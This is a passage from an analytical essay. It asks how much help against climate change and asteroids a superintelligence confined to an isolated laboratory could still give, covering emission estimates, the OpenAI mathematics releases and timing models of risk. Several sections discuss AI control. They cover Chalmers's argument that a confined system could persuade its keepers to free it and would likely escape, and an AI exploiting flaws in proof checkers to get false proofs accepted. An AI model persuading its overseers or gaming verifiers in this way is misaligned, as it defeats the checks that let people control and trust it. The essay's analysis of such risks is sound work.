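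Operating an energy system depends on prediction, since operators have to forecast the wind, balance supply with demand and decide when to charge the batteries. Special-purpose AI already does this well, and DeepMind has reported that its forecasts raised the value of wind power by about 20%. Wider use is limited mostly by a shortage of skilled people and accessible data. The IEA surveyed energy companies and, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, identified a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Grid operators who can't get the data, or hire anyone to use the software, will gain little from better software.

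Governments have to agree on who pays. In November 2026 they met in Turkey for COP31, the yearly United Nations climate summit. Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială ar putea crește emisiile de carbon cu 70%* (2026) reports that a draft agreement of 19 November dropped every explicit reference to fossil fuels. Rich countries have promised poorer ones $300 billion a year by 2035, but the negotiators hadn't settled how to raise it. A superintelligence might find a bargain that every government preferred to the present deadlock, roughly as Radoff hoped. But governments that live on oil sales already know what oil does to the climate, so better information about the harm may not change their position.

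Carbon removal is short of knowledge, money and energy. According to ZDFheute's *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), new removal technologies take out in a year what fossil fuels emit in half an hour, which is about 2 million tonnes. The CO2 in air is so dilute that even a perfect machine would need about 130 kilowatt-hours to separate a tonne of it. Present machines need many times that, so better chemistry would help a great deal. A superintelligence could bring the machines closer to this minimum but couldn't get below it. To remove 40 billion tonnes, roughly a year's emissions, even perfect machines would use 5,200 terawatt-hours (TWh), about a sixth of the electricity the world generates in a year.

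Reflecting sunlight would be much cheaper. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, threw enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two, and specially built aircraft could do something similar. Scientists don't know enough about how this would affect rainfall, and governments have never agreed on who would choose the temperature. Better models would help predict the rainfall, but getting governments to agree is harder, because a country that expects to lose its monsoon will object however good the model is.

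Adapting to a warmer climate requires sea walls, cooler buildings, hardier crops and better warnings. Most of this needs money, though some also needs research. Google's Flood Hub, a special-purpose AI system, already forecasts floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries, but people who receive a warning still need a road out and somewhere to go.

### Estimates of what AI could cut

The most cautious estimate comes from the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. It covers what would happen if companies widely adopted existing AI applications, such as software that finds methane leaks, plans lorry routes or adjusts office heating. IEA's *AI and climate change* puts the savings at 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2035. That is about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), which quotes the IEA's judgement that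 the savings are "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change". The estimate leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might bring. It also assumes wide adoption, but the IEA saw "no momentum" that would ensure this and thought the real effect might be marginal.

The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of climate change in 2006, and his colleagues are more optimistic. They studied three sectors that together produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases. They rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each clean product was in 2023 and would be in 2035 with and without help from AI. They then converted the ratings into market shares using S-curves, which describe how past technologies spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again. For power and cars, they also estimated how much more use people would get from the same equipment.

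| Sector | What AI would do | Yearly cut by 2035 (billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Get up to 20% more out of solar and wind farms through forecasting and grid management | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Find proteins that make substitutes taste better and, in the most ambitious case, cost no more than the originals | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Fill more seats through ride-sharing; find cheaper batteries; place charging points well | 0.5 to 0.6 |
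| Total | | 3.2 to 5.4 |

More than half of the upper figure depends on substitutes for meat and dairy. In the most ambitious case, these take 27–50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8–14% without AI's help. That projection is a guess about how good the substitutes will taste and how many people will want them. Stern and colleagues also leave out *rebound effects*, in which people use the savings to consume more. For example, if AI makes car journeys cheaper and easier, some bus passengers will switch to cars. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings because Systemiq, a consultancy that took part in the study, holds the data and does not publish them.

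According to ZDFheute, the United Nations has calculated that emissions must fall to 45% below their 2025 level by 2035 for warming to return to 1.5 °C by the end of the century, while countries' present plans would cut them by 15% at most. The gap is 30% of about 58 billion tonnes, or about 17 billion tonnes a year. The savings the IEA estimates would close about a twelfth of this gap, and those Stern and colleagues estimate would close between a fifth and a third. Even a twelfth would be a large contribution from one technology.

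These estimates cover AI that already exists or that specialists could build with present methods, and most of it is special-purpose. None of them measures what superintelligence would add. Confining frontier AI to isolated laboratories would not affect grid forecasting or leak detection, so most of these savings would still be possible under confinement.

### The quality of the evidence

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) examined 154 claims of climate benefits from AI. The claims came from eight sources, including the IEA's report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and documents from Google and Microsoft. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic papers, while 29% cited company publications and 36% cited nothing.

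Some well-known figures proved unreliable when Joshi traced them. Google had repeatedly said that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. Joshi followed the references back to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated the figure from its experience with clients. Google also reported that a tool for planning rooftop solar panels would help its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions. That figure counted the savings from all the panels, including those that people would have installed without the tool.

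Joshi classed 150 of the 154 claims as being about "traditional" AI, which predicts, recognises images or does some other narrow task. The other four concerned general chatbots of the kind that drive most of the growth in data centres. David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded the organisation Climate Change AI, has complained that companies use the benefits of traditional AI to excuse the energy use of chatbots, when "we can have the former without the latter".

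The review also has weaknesses. Joshi wrote it for campaign groups, and he counted claims, so a minor saving weighs as much as a huge one. He judged the references but not the modelling behind the largest estimates. He also put narrow uses of language models in the "traditional" group, which makes the division look cleaner than it is. His sources date from 2023 to 2025, when frontier models were much worse at science than they are now. He gives good reason to distrust particular numbers and to think that the benefits so far have come from special-purpose AI, but we can't infer from his evidence what a far more capable general system would do.

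### What AI itself emits

Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA projected 945 TWh for 2030 in its 2025 report and 950 TWh in its 2026 update, or about 3% of the world's electricity. AI accounts for most of the growth but only part of the total.

The IEA puts data centres' emissions from electricity at about 180 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, or 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At the same rate per kilowatt-hour, emissions would be about 210 million tonnes in 2025 and about 410 million in 2030. The IEA expects grids to get cleaner and projects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. If companies adopt AI faster, the total could reach 500 million, according to RiEnergia. Emissions depend heavily on the power source. Cotidianul reports a newer IEA forecast that natural gas will supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, and coal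 about half of AI data centres' electricity in China.

Joshi (2026), in *BRIEFING*, is more pessimistic. He counts emissions over the industry's whole life cycle and finds that AI may already emit more than all international aviation. He also calculates that, if growth continued unchecked, the expansion of AI data centres would cause more emissions in 2035 alone than electric cars are likely to save in the previous ten years. Counting the whole life cycle is reasonable, since making chips and pouring concrete also cause emissions. But the 2035 estimate assumes the present boom will continue for nearly a decade, and the IEA thinks that shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections have made the fastest near-term growth less likely.

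AI could also raise emissions by making people richer. The IEA's 2026 report estimates that economic growth driven by AI would add 1–4% to the world's energy demand by 2035. Well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption that year if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. The two effects might roughly cancel out. The IEA adds that energy policies and technologies would matter far more than either.

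AI's own emissions hardly matter to the choice about isolation. Confinement would probably save some electricity, because a developer that couldn't sell its models would need fewer computers to run them. But emissions of 350 million tonnes a year for ten years would total 3.5 billion tonnes and warm the planet by less than two thousandths of a degree.

### Fusion, materials and faster research

The estimates above leave out the breakthroughs that people have in mind when they hope superintelligence will fix the climate. Suppose a superintelligence did fifty years of energy research in two or three. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted a similar speedup in biology, with 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, and expected AI to improve carbon removal and clean energy too.

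Fusion is the usual example. A fusion plant would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, using abundant fuel and emitting no CO2. The obstacles include controlling a gas at more than 100 million degrees and finding materials that can survive years of bombardment by neutrons. These are problems of knowledge, and AI has already helped a little. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a neural network to shape the hot gas inside an experimental reactor by adjusting its magnets. A superintelligence might find a far better design than those physicists are now building.

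A superintelligence would then have to get the fusion plants built. The world generates about 31,000 TWh of electricity a year, and a large fusion plant might produce 8 TWh, so replacing all of it would take nearly 4,000 plants. Electricity is also only about a fifth of the energy people use. If engineers started with one plant and the number doubled every two years, reaching 4,000 would take 24 years. Solar panels would keep getting cheaper during that time, so they might do half the job before enough fusion plants were running.

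New materials could spread faster, because a factory can often adopt a better battery or catalyst without replacing everything around it. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had identified more than 2 million possible new crystals, but the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the results and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. A better system would choose better candidates, but somebody would still have to make each material, test whether it lasts and work out how to produce it by the tonne.

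The argument from need is strongest if the superintelligence does more than research. If it could run robots that build factories, and the factories built more robots, the number of plants might double every six months instead of every two years, and 24 years would shrink to six. Clean energy might become so cheap that no treaty was necessary. This has partly happened already. Solar panels fell in price by about 90% in the 2010s, and many countries that had promised very little then installed a great many of them. Low prices can partly replace agreement, which is the charitable reading of Schmidt's bet. But neighbours may still object to a power line, owners of existing coal plants will want to keep running them as long as the fuel is cheap enough, and nobody profits from pulling CO2 out of the air unless a government pays for it.

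An industry that large would also be very hard to reconcile with isolation, because a superintelligence would control machines all over the world. A sealed laboratory could perhaps release instructions for making a better battery, but it could not supply a robot workforce.

### What a ten-year delay would add to warming

The Earth warms roughly in proportion to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for the world's governments, gave a best estimate in 2021 of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. So:

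extra warming ≈ 0.45 °C × extra CO2 in billions of tonnes ÷ 1,000

Suppose that isolation delays superintelligence by ten years, that CO2 emissions stay at about 40 billion tonnes a year until it arrives, and that it ends them all the day it arrives. The delay then adds 400 billion tonnes of CO2 and 0.18 °C of warming. The panel's likely range for the warming factor, 0.27 to 0.63 °C per trillion tonnes of CO2, puts the extra warming between 0.11 and 0.25 °C. Using the 2026 total of 43.3 billion tonnes instead of 40 raises the best estimate to just under 0.2 °C.

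That is a generous assumption, because every petrol car, coal plant and cement kiln would have to stop emitting overnight. If emissions instead took 30 years to fall steadily to zero after superintelligence arrived, a ten-year delay would have added only 67 billion tonnes by the time it ended, enough for 0.03 °C of warming. But if nothing else ever reduced emissions, slow deployment would only postpone the rest of the extra warming, because the whole 30-year decline would start ten years late and the difference would eventually grow to the same 400 billion tonnes.

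The total shrinks if people are also cutting emissions by ordinary means. Suppose that without superintelligence emissions would fall steadily to zero over 60 years, which means a cut of about 17% in the first ten years, slightly more than the United Nations expects from present plans. A ten-year delay would then add 183 billion tonnes if superintelligence doubled the speed of the decline, or 73 billion if it made the decline a quarter faster.

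| Assumption | Extra CO2 from a ten-year delay (billion tonnes) | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends emissions at once; otherwise they never fall | 400 | 0.18 °C |
| Superintelligence ends emissions over 30 years; otherwise they never fall | 67 after ten years, 400 in the end | 0.03 °C, then 0.18 °C |
| Ordinary tools end emissions over 60 years; superintelligence doubles the speed | 183 | 0.08 °C |
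| Ordinary tools end emissions over 60 years; superintelligence makes the decline a quarter faster | 73 | 0.03 °C |

The last two rows seem the most realistic, though the speeds in them are invented. Their 0.03 to 0.08 °C is small compared with the roughly 1.4 °C by which people have already warmed the Earth. It isn't negligible, because it would affect everyone alive and many people not yet born. Some damage, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, may also come in sudden steps, and a tenth of a degree could determine whether one occurs.

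The 0.18 °C upper bound covers only CO2 emissions, and methane and other gases would add somewhat to it. A superintelligence could also persuade governments to reflect sunlight, which could cool the planet by half a degree or more within a few years, so delaying it would mean ten years without that cooling. However, people could reflect sunlight themselves with ordinary aircraft, so the delay would mainly deprive them of the superintelligence's help in persuading governments.

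Carbon removal makes the delay look less serious. If a superintelligence that arrived ten years late made removal very cheap, people could take the extra 400 billion tonnes back out of the air. The delay would still mean a period of extra heat, with whatever deaths and losses it caused, but most of the warming would not be permanent. So anyone who thinks superintelligence could do almost anything about the climate should also think it could repair much of the damage done while people waited for it.

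### Biodiversity and pollution

Species loss is different because it is irreversible. People drive species to extinction mainly by clearing land for farming, overfishing, hunting, spreading invasive species and changing the climate. They already know how to stop clearing a forest, but they lack the money to protect it and an agreement with the people who make a living by cutting it down. Knowledge is lacking in some areas, since biologists haven't named most species. The most useful invention might be a meat substitute that people preferred to beef, because it would free an enormous amount of pasture. Stern and colleagues think that special-purpose AI could help to find one. A ten-year delay could therefore cause some extinctions, though ranchers and governments would decide the fate of most species.

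What superintelligence would add against pollution varies more from case to case. Dirty air kills millions of people a year, mostly through smoke from fuels that have cleaner substitutes. Beijing cut its fine-particle pollution by more than half in the decade after 2013 by closing coal boilers, moving factories and tightening vehicle standards. Countries also banned leaded petrol one by one, until Algeria became the last to stop selling it in 2021. Efforts against air pollution therefore mainly lack money and enforcement. Some other pollutants are harder to deal with. For example, nobody has a cheap way to remove "forever chemicals", the long-lasting compounds in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, from soil and water once they have spread. A superintelligence might make a large difference to this chemistry problem, and ten years of waiting would leave much more to clean up.

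## Checking which benefits can leave an isolated laboratory

A superintelligence in an isolated laboratory could help against asteroids or climate change only if something got out of the laboratory. The philosopher David Chalmers made the general point in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). A singularity, as Chalmers defined it in *The Singularity: A Reply*, is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. He thought developers should start the process inside a virtual world, where they could study the systems before connecting them to anything. He called the ideal version, from which nothing at all could get out, a "leakproof singularity", and then argued that it would be impossible or at least pointless:

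1. An AI system is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them.
2. The smallest such effect is that somebody observes it.
3. Anyone who observes it learns something, so information has got out.
4. A system from which nothing gets out is therefore useless.

Information that leaves the laboratory can also influence the people who control what gets out. Chalmers imagined a confined system making the argument from need itself, by telling its keepers about the diseases it could cure and the people who would die in the coming months if it stayed inside. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to get out would almost certainly succeed, even without talking to anyone, if it had read enough human writing to predict how its observers would react. So he advised developers to keep information about people from getting in as well.

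It is hard to follow that advice and still build a useful system. A system can't work out an asteroid's orbit without observations, and developers of frontier models have already ignored the advice by training them on enormous amounts of human writing. Chalmers is confident that a superintelligence would escape, but this is more convincing for one that can hold long conversations with its keepers than for one that can only write files for other people's software to test. He still favoured isolation for the early stages, because it is safer than letting an untested system act on the world, and suggested removing the barriers gradually.

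Every useful laboratory therefore has an outlet, and its managers have to decide what to let through. Limiting the amount of information isn't enough, because even a short output can be hard to check. The word "launch" contains very little information, but nobody can tell from it whether launching is wise. By contrast, a computer can check every step of a thousand-page proof before anyone relies on it.

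### What has to cross the boundary

| Kind of benefit | Examples | What crosses the boundary | How people outside can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable results | A proof, an orbit, a spacecraft design | A file, perhaps only once | By calculation or simulation, before relying on it |
| Results that need experiments | A battery material, a fusion reactor | Files in both directions, many times | By making the thing and measuring it, over months or years |
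| Live operation | Balancing a power grid, running factories | Instructions and data, all the time | Mostly by watching what happens once the system is in control |
| Persuasion | Talking governments into a climate treaty | Words addressed to the people who decide | Poorly, because the words also influence whoever is judging them |

An isolated laboratory can't run a power grid, because operators have to correct imbalances within seconds and reviewers need hours or days to read a file. But it could design a controller for engineers to test before installing. This works well if the controller is a short program that the engineers can read. If it is a neural network with billions of numbers, they can only test it in the situations they think of, and it might behave badly in others. A more general controller also brings the laboratory closer to releasing the AI itself.

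The laboratory could handle persuasion in a similar way. If a superintelligence drafted a climate treaty, each government's own staff could work out what the terms would cost their country. The laboratory could release the draft and hold back any speeches meant to win over ministers. Withholding the speeches would lose some of the benefit, since they might have worked, but Chalmers's warning applies most directly to them.

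### When checking is cheaper than finding

Suppose somebody wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. Finding them by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication, which works no matter who suggested the numbers or why. Checkable results like this are especially suitable for an isolated laboratory, because people can use them without trusting the system that produced them.

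The same thing happens on a much larger scale. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), about ten thousand agents searched for 88 hours to find it. A second model then took 17 hours to write a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anyone with the Lean file can now check the proof without repeating the search.

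Checking is sometimes slow because the only real test is to wait, as when a manufacturer wants to know whether a battery will last fifteen years. It is also hard to check that a design has no hidden faults. An engineer can show that a bridge holds a 40-tonne lorry by driving one across, but can't test every combination of wind and traffic that might bring it down.

A correct result may also be dangerous. A fast method for factoring very large numbers would be easy to confirm, and it would break much of the encryption that protects bank payments. Correct instructions for making a deadly pathogen would also be dangerous. A proof checker can't assess these dangers, so reviewers at the outlet have to consider what people could do with a result as well as whether it is right.

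### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

The largest trial so far of getting results from a closed system began on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, containing new results from a model the company had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium product.

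The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also corrected 14 others. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the withdrawn group had no Lean proofs. Mowshowitz thinks the rest must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. That is some evidence of reliability, but mathematicians can only find mistakes in papers they can follow. A mathematician reports in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

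Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean versions. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

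Without machine checking, these results take far more work to check than to find. If a specialist needed two weeks for each manuscript, the remaining 719 would take one person about 28 years. An isolated laboratory that released results at this rate would soon overwhelm its own reviewers, who might start approving results unread. The laboratory would do better to release machine-checked results first, as some mathematicians wanted OpenAI to do.

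People may misunderstand what a successful Lean check has confirmed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a correct proof that no longer contained the fault. They found a related problem in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, which at one point claims a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves and at another uses a different argument from the code. The theorem itself may well be correct, and Hansen believes that the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A sound Lean proof is enough for somebody who only needs a correct answer, but mathematicians who want to build on the method also need the written explanation to be right.

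The announcement can also be wrong. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on a sound foundation. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof secret while they checked it. They released the Lean code first and the rest a month after the announcement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, points out that the code proves a weak form of existence, which is not enough to solve the prize problem under its official description. Woit is a harsh critic of OpenAI, but anyone can check this claim by comparing the theorem with that description.

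The committee did roughly the job that reviewers at a sealed laboratory would do. Woit complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the secrecy left the company's claims unchallenged for a month, because the people who could have corrected them had nothing to read. A sealed laboratory could avoid this by announcing nothing until it was ready to publish the evidence.

People also have to trust the checking software. An AI system that is good at finding flaws in software might find one in a proof checker and use it to get a false proof accepted. Using several independent checkers makes this harder, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. In November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about which calculations are inherently difficult. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026)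 reports that Anthropic's proof passed three checkers that different programmers had written independently.

So valuable results can leave a laboratory while the model stays inside. OpenAI's model was unreleased rather than isolated, but mathematicians outside the company could read its answers without being able to ask it anything, much as they would if it were in an isolated laboratory. Confinement would make it permanent practice for companies to test closed models on hard research problems. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release disapproves of this practice altogether, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

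### The enzyme that two groups found

Biology is a harder test, because a computer can't confirm what a molecule does. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists had asked for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

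The pattern resembles one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Dario Amodei suspected that Anthropic had found a new way to edit genes. By October, outside scientists were more cautious. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Nobody had established what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work. Anyone with the database can look up the pattern the agents found, but its use depends on experiments that may take years.

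Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his group had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that he and his colleagues had used Claude regularly for three years and shared key findings with it, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the group's unpublished work. It adds that Anthropic accepts that others had already identified the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

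Whether an isolated laboratory could have made the same discovery depends on who is right. If Anthropic is right, the laboratory could have done it with a stored copy of the database and a few biologists to do the experiments. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the discovery depended on information from outside researchers who were talking to the model, and a sealed laboratory would have missed it. Anthropic's account has more support so far, though outsiders can't inspect the company's training data.

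### An asteroid with twenty years' warning

Suppose that astronomers find an asteroid 300 metres across that will hit the Earth in twenty years, and that a superintelligence exists in a sealed laboratory. Deflecting the asteroid would take about ten spacecraft like DART, or one much heavier one. The work might go like this:

1. *Ask.* Astronomers save their observations on a disk, and staff carry it in. No connection needed.
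2. *Compute the orbit.* The system sends out an orbit and a list of the most useful further observations. Astronomers check the orbit with their own software, and new observations soon show whether it was right. No connection needed.
3. *Scout.* A space agency sends a probe to measure the asteroid's mass and structure, and staff carry in the data. No connection needed.
4. *Design.* The system sends out plans for the spacecraft and its route. Engineers run their own simulations, test the parts and reject anything that they can't understand. No connection needed.
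5. *Decide.* Governments choose a plan, using risk estimates that several independent teams have repeated. No connection needed, and there is good reason not to let the system lobby the governments.
6. *Fly.* Special-purpose software steers the final approach, as it did for DART's last four hours. No connected general system needed.
7. *Measure.* Telescopes show how far the asteroid has moved. If the push was too weak, the agency sends another spacecraft. No connection needed.

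Isolation would still cause delays. If the agencies exchanged files with the laboratory 30 times, with a two-week review each time, they would lose 60 weeks out of twenty years. For a comet with only 22 months' warning, 60 weeks would be nearly two-thirds of the time available. Reviewers would probably rush, or somebody would propose connecting the system directly. So isolation is hardest to maintain in the rare emergency where superintelligence would add most, though it is easy to maintain for almost any asteroid that astronomers find early.

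### A new battery material

Suppose a manufacturer wants a battery made entirely from cheap, common materials, so that poorer countries can afford to store solar power. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Step | What happens | Time | Would a connected general system help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the target | The manufacturer sends in limits on cost, weight and lifetime | Weeks | No |
| Propose materials | The system sends out a ranked list of recipes | Days | No |
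| Make and measure samples | Chemists outside try the recipes and send back the results, 20 times | 120 weeks | Yes, it could save about 40 weeks |
| Test for ageing | Machines charge and discharge the best cells 2,000 times | 22 months | Hardly |
| Build a factory | Engineers use the system's designs and send back problems | Several years | Yes, especially if it could run the machines |
| Use the batteries | Grid operators charge and discharge them with special-purpose software | Decades | No |

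Each round of samples takes four weeks in the chemists' laboratory and two more for review and carrying files, so the 20 rounds take 120 weeks instead of 80. The ageing test takes 22 months because a cell that completes three full cycles a day needs 667 days to complete 2,000. Chemists can speed up the test by heating the cells, but they then have to estimate how the cells would age at normal temperatures.

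In this example, no step strictly requires a connected general system, and isolation adds less than a year before the factory stage. That is much less than the ten-year delay in building superintelligence assumed earlier. But review would matter more if the other steps got faster. With robots that finished each round in a day, the 20 rounds would take 20 days without review and 300 days with it. The laboratory could avoid most of that wait by putting the robots inside its own fence, but this would give the system machines that can make chemicals.

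### Special-purpose AI outside the laboratory

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can get most of what they want without superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the main danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He wants governments to stop such systems from being built, and developers to build powerful tools that stay under human control. His proposal goes further than confinement, since he would not want superintelligence even in a sealed laboratory. The tools he wants need not be special-purpose, but special-purpose AI is the clearest example.

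DeepMind's AlphaFold, one such tool, has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins without needing an internet connection or the ability to make its own plans. Most of the proven help from AI with asteroids and climate change also comes from tools of this kind.

The usual reply is that general systems speed up all research, while special-purpose tools have to be built one at a time. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters worked out over half a century, and few other problems come with so much good data. The mathematical manuscripts support this reply. One model, working mostly from a single prompt, produced results in algebra, geometry, number theory and computer science without a new tool for each. Kevin Bryan, an economist whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks a laboratory's top priority should now be to do the same for medicine and battery efficiency.

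Unlike mathematics, however, medicine and battery research need experiments. If a ten-year project is half thinking and half experiments, a system that thinks instantly would shorten it to five years. That would still be an enormous gain across all of science, and Aguirre's tools might not match it. His case is therefore strongest for problems that people can already define and measure, such as finding asteroids in images, and weakest where nobody yet knows what sort of tool to build.

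The reply is a better objection to Aguirre than to isolated laboratories, because a confined laboratory would still have its general system and could use it to design special-purpose tools for everyone else. But it couldn't let several million researchers each ask about the problem they know best. Its managers would have to choose the questions, as OpenAI chose its 4,000. They would presumably give priority to a dangerous asteroid or a better battery, and a vet with an unusual question about sheep might wait for years.

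## Comparing the cost of delay with the risk removed

An isolated laboratory could supply much of the help we want against asteroids and climate change, though often later than a connected one would. To weigh that delay against the risk that isolation removes, we need to measure both in the same unit. The simplest is the chance that humanity survives, but counting the lives of people alive today gives a very different answer.

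### When waiting pays

Damon Binder worked out a very simple model of this choice in 2021. He assumed that people can build superintelligence whenever they like. If it goes well, it ends all other dangers, and if it goes badly, everyone dies. His model needs two quantities:

- λ is the background risk, the chance per year that something else wipes out humanity.
- p(t) is the chance that a superintelligence built in year t goes well.

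To reach a good future, people have to survive until year t and then succeed. Their chance of surviving that long is e^(−λt), so their overall chance is

W(t) = e^(−λt) × p(t)

Waiting slightly longer changes this chance at the rate

W′(t) = e^(−λt) × (p′(t) − λp(t))

where p′ is the yearly rise in p. The change is positive, and waiting pays, as long as

p′ ÷ p > λ

People should wait as long as a year of safety work raises their chance of success by a larger proportion than a year of background risk lowers it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes the best time to build as the point where the two rates are equal. If the chance of success is 80% and another year's work would raise it to 81%, the proportional gain is 1.25%, so waiting is a mistake only if the background risk is above 1.25% a year.

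The rule gets more useful if the transition risk, 1 − p, falls by a steady proportion α each year. Then p′ = α(1 − p), and the two sides balance when α(1 − p) = λp. Solving for 1 − p gives

highest transition risk worth taking = λ ÷ (α + λ)

In Binder's example, alignment work lowers the transition risk by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. The highest risk worth taking is then 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1%. If the transition risk starts at 10%, it takes about 23 years to fall that far.

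Slow progress on alignment is a reason to accept more risk. If the transition risk falls by only 1% a year, the limit in the same example rises to about 9%. If the background risk never falls towards zero, people should eventually build superintelligence however dangerous it is, because otherwise something else will kill them.

The acceptable risk under this rule also depends on who applies it. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would accept a transition risk of 9%, although the limit for humanity as a whole is 1%. Binder pointed out that a new safety technique could therefore do harm. If it cuts the transition risk from 15% to 5%, a government that would have waited may go ahead, even though everyone else would be better off if it waited. Isolation could have the same effect if it makes a frightened government confident enough to start.

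### Ord's estimates of the background risk

The best-known estimates to put into Binder's rule come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gives the chance that each of several dangers causes an existential catastrophe within a century. The last column of the table applies the rule to each danger, assuming the transition risk falls by 10% a year.

| Danger that superintelligence would end | Ord's estimate per century | Highest transition risk worth taking |
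|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 300 |
| Other and unforeseen human-made dangers | About 1 in 19 | 1 in 190 |
| Everything except AI | About 1 in 11 | 1 in 110 |

If asteroids were the only other danger, people should wait until the chance of disaster from superintelligence was below one in ten million. For climate change, they should wait until it was below one in 10,000. Hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks the risk is anywhere near that low.

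Together, all the dangers except AI justify accepting a transition risk of about 0.9%, almost the same as in Binder's example. More than 95% of this background risk comes from engineered pandemics and from other or unforeseen human-made dangers. Asteroids and climate change contribute about 1%. So people who want superintelligence soon to protect humanity's survival have a much better argument if they cite engineered pandemics. But a superintelligence might also help somebody find one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin.

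Ord (2024) has since revised his views in a lecture, *The Precipice revisited*. He judged that the risk from climate change is falling, because countries have made progress on emissions and extreme warming now looks less likely. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that a new arms race was possible. Neither change affects the comparison much. If nuclear war were ten times as dangerous as Ord first estimated, it would still justify accepting a transition risk of only about one in 1,000.

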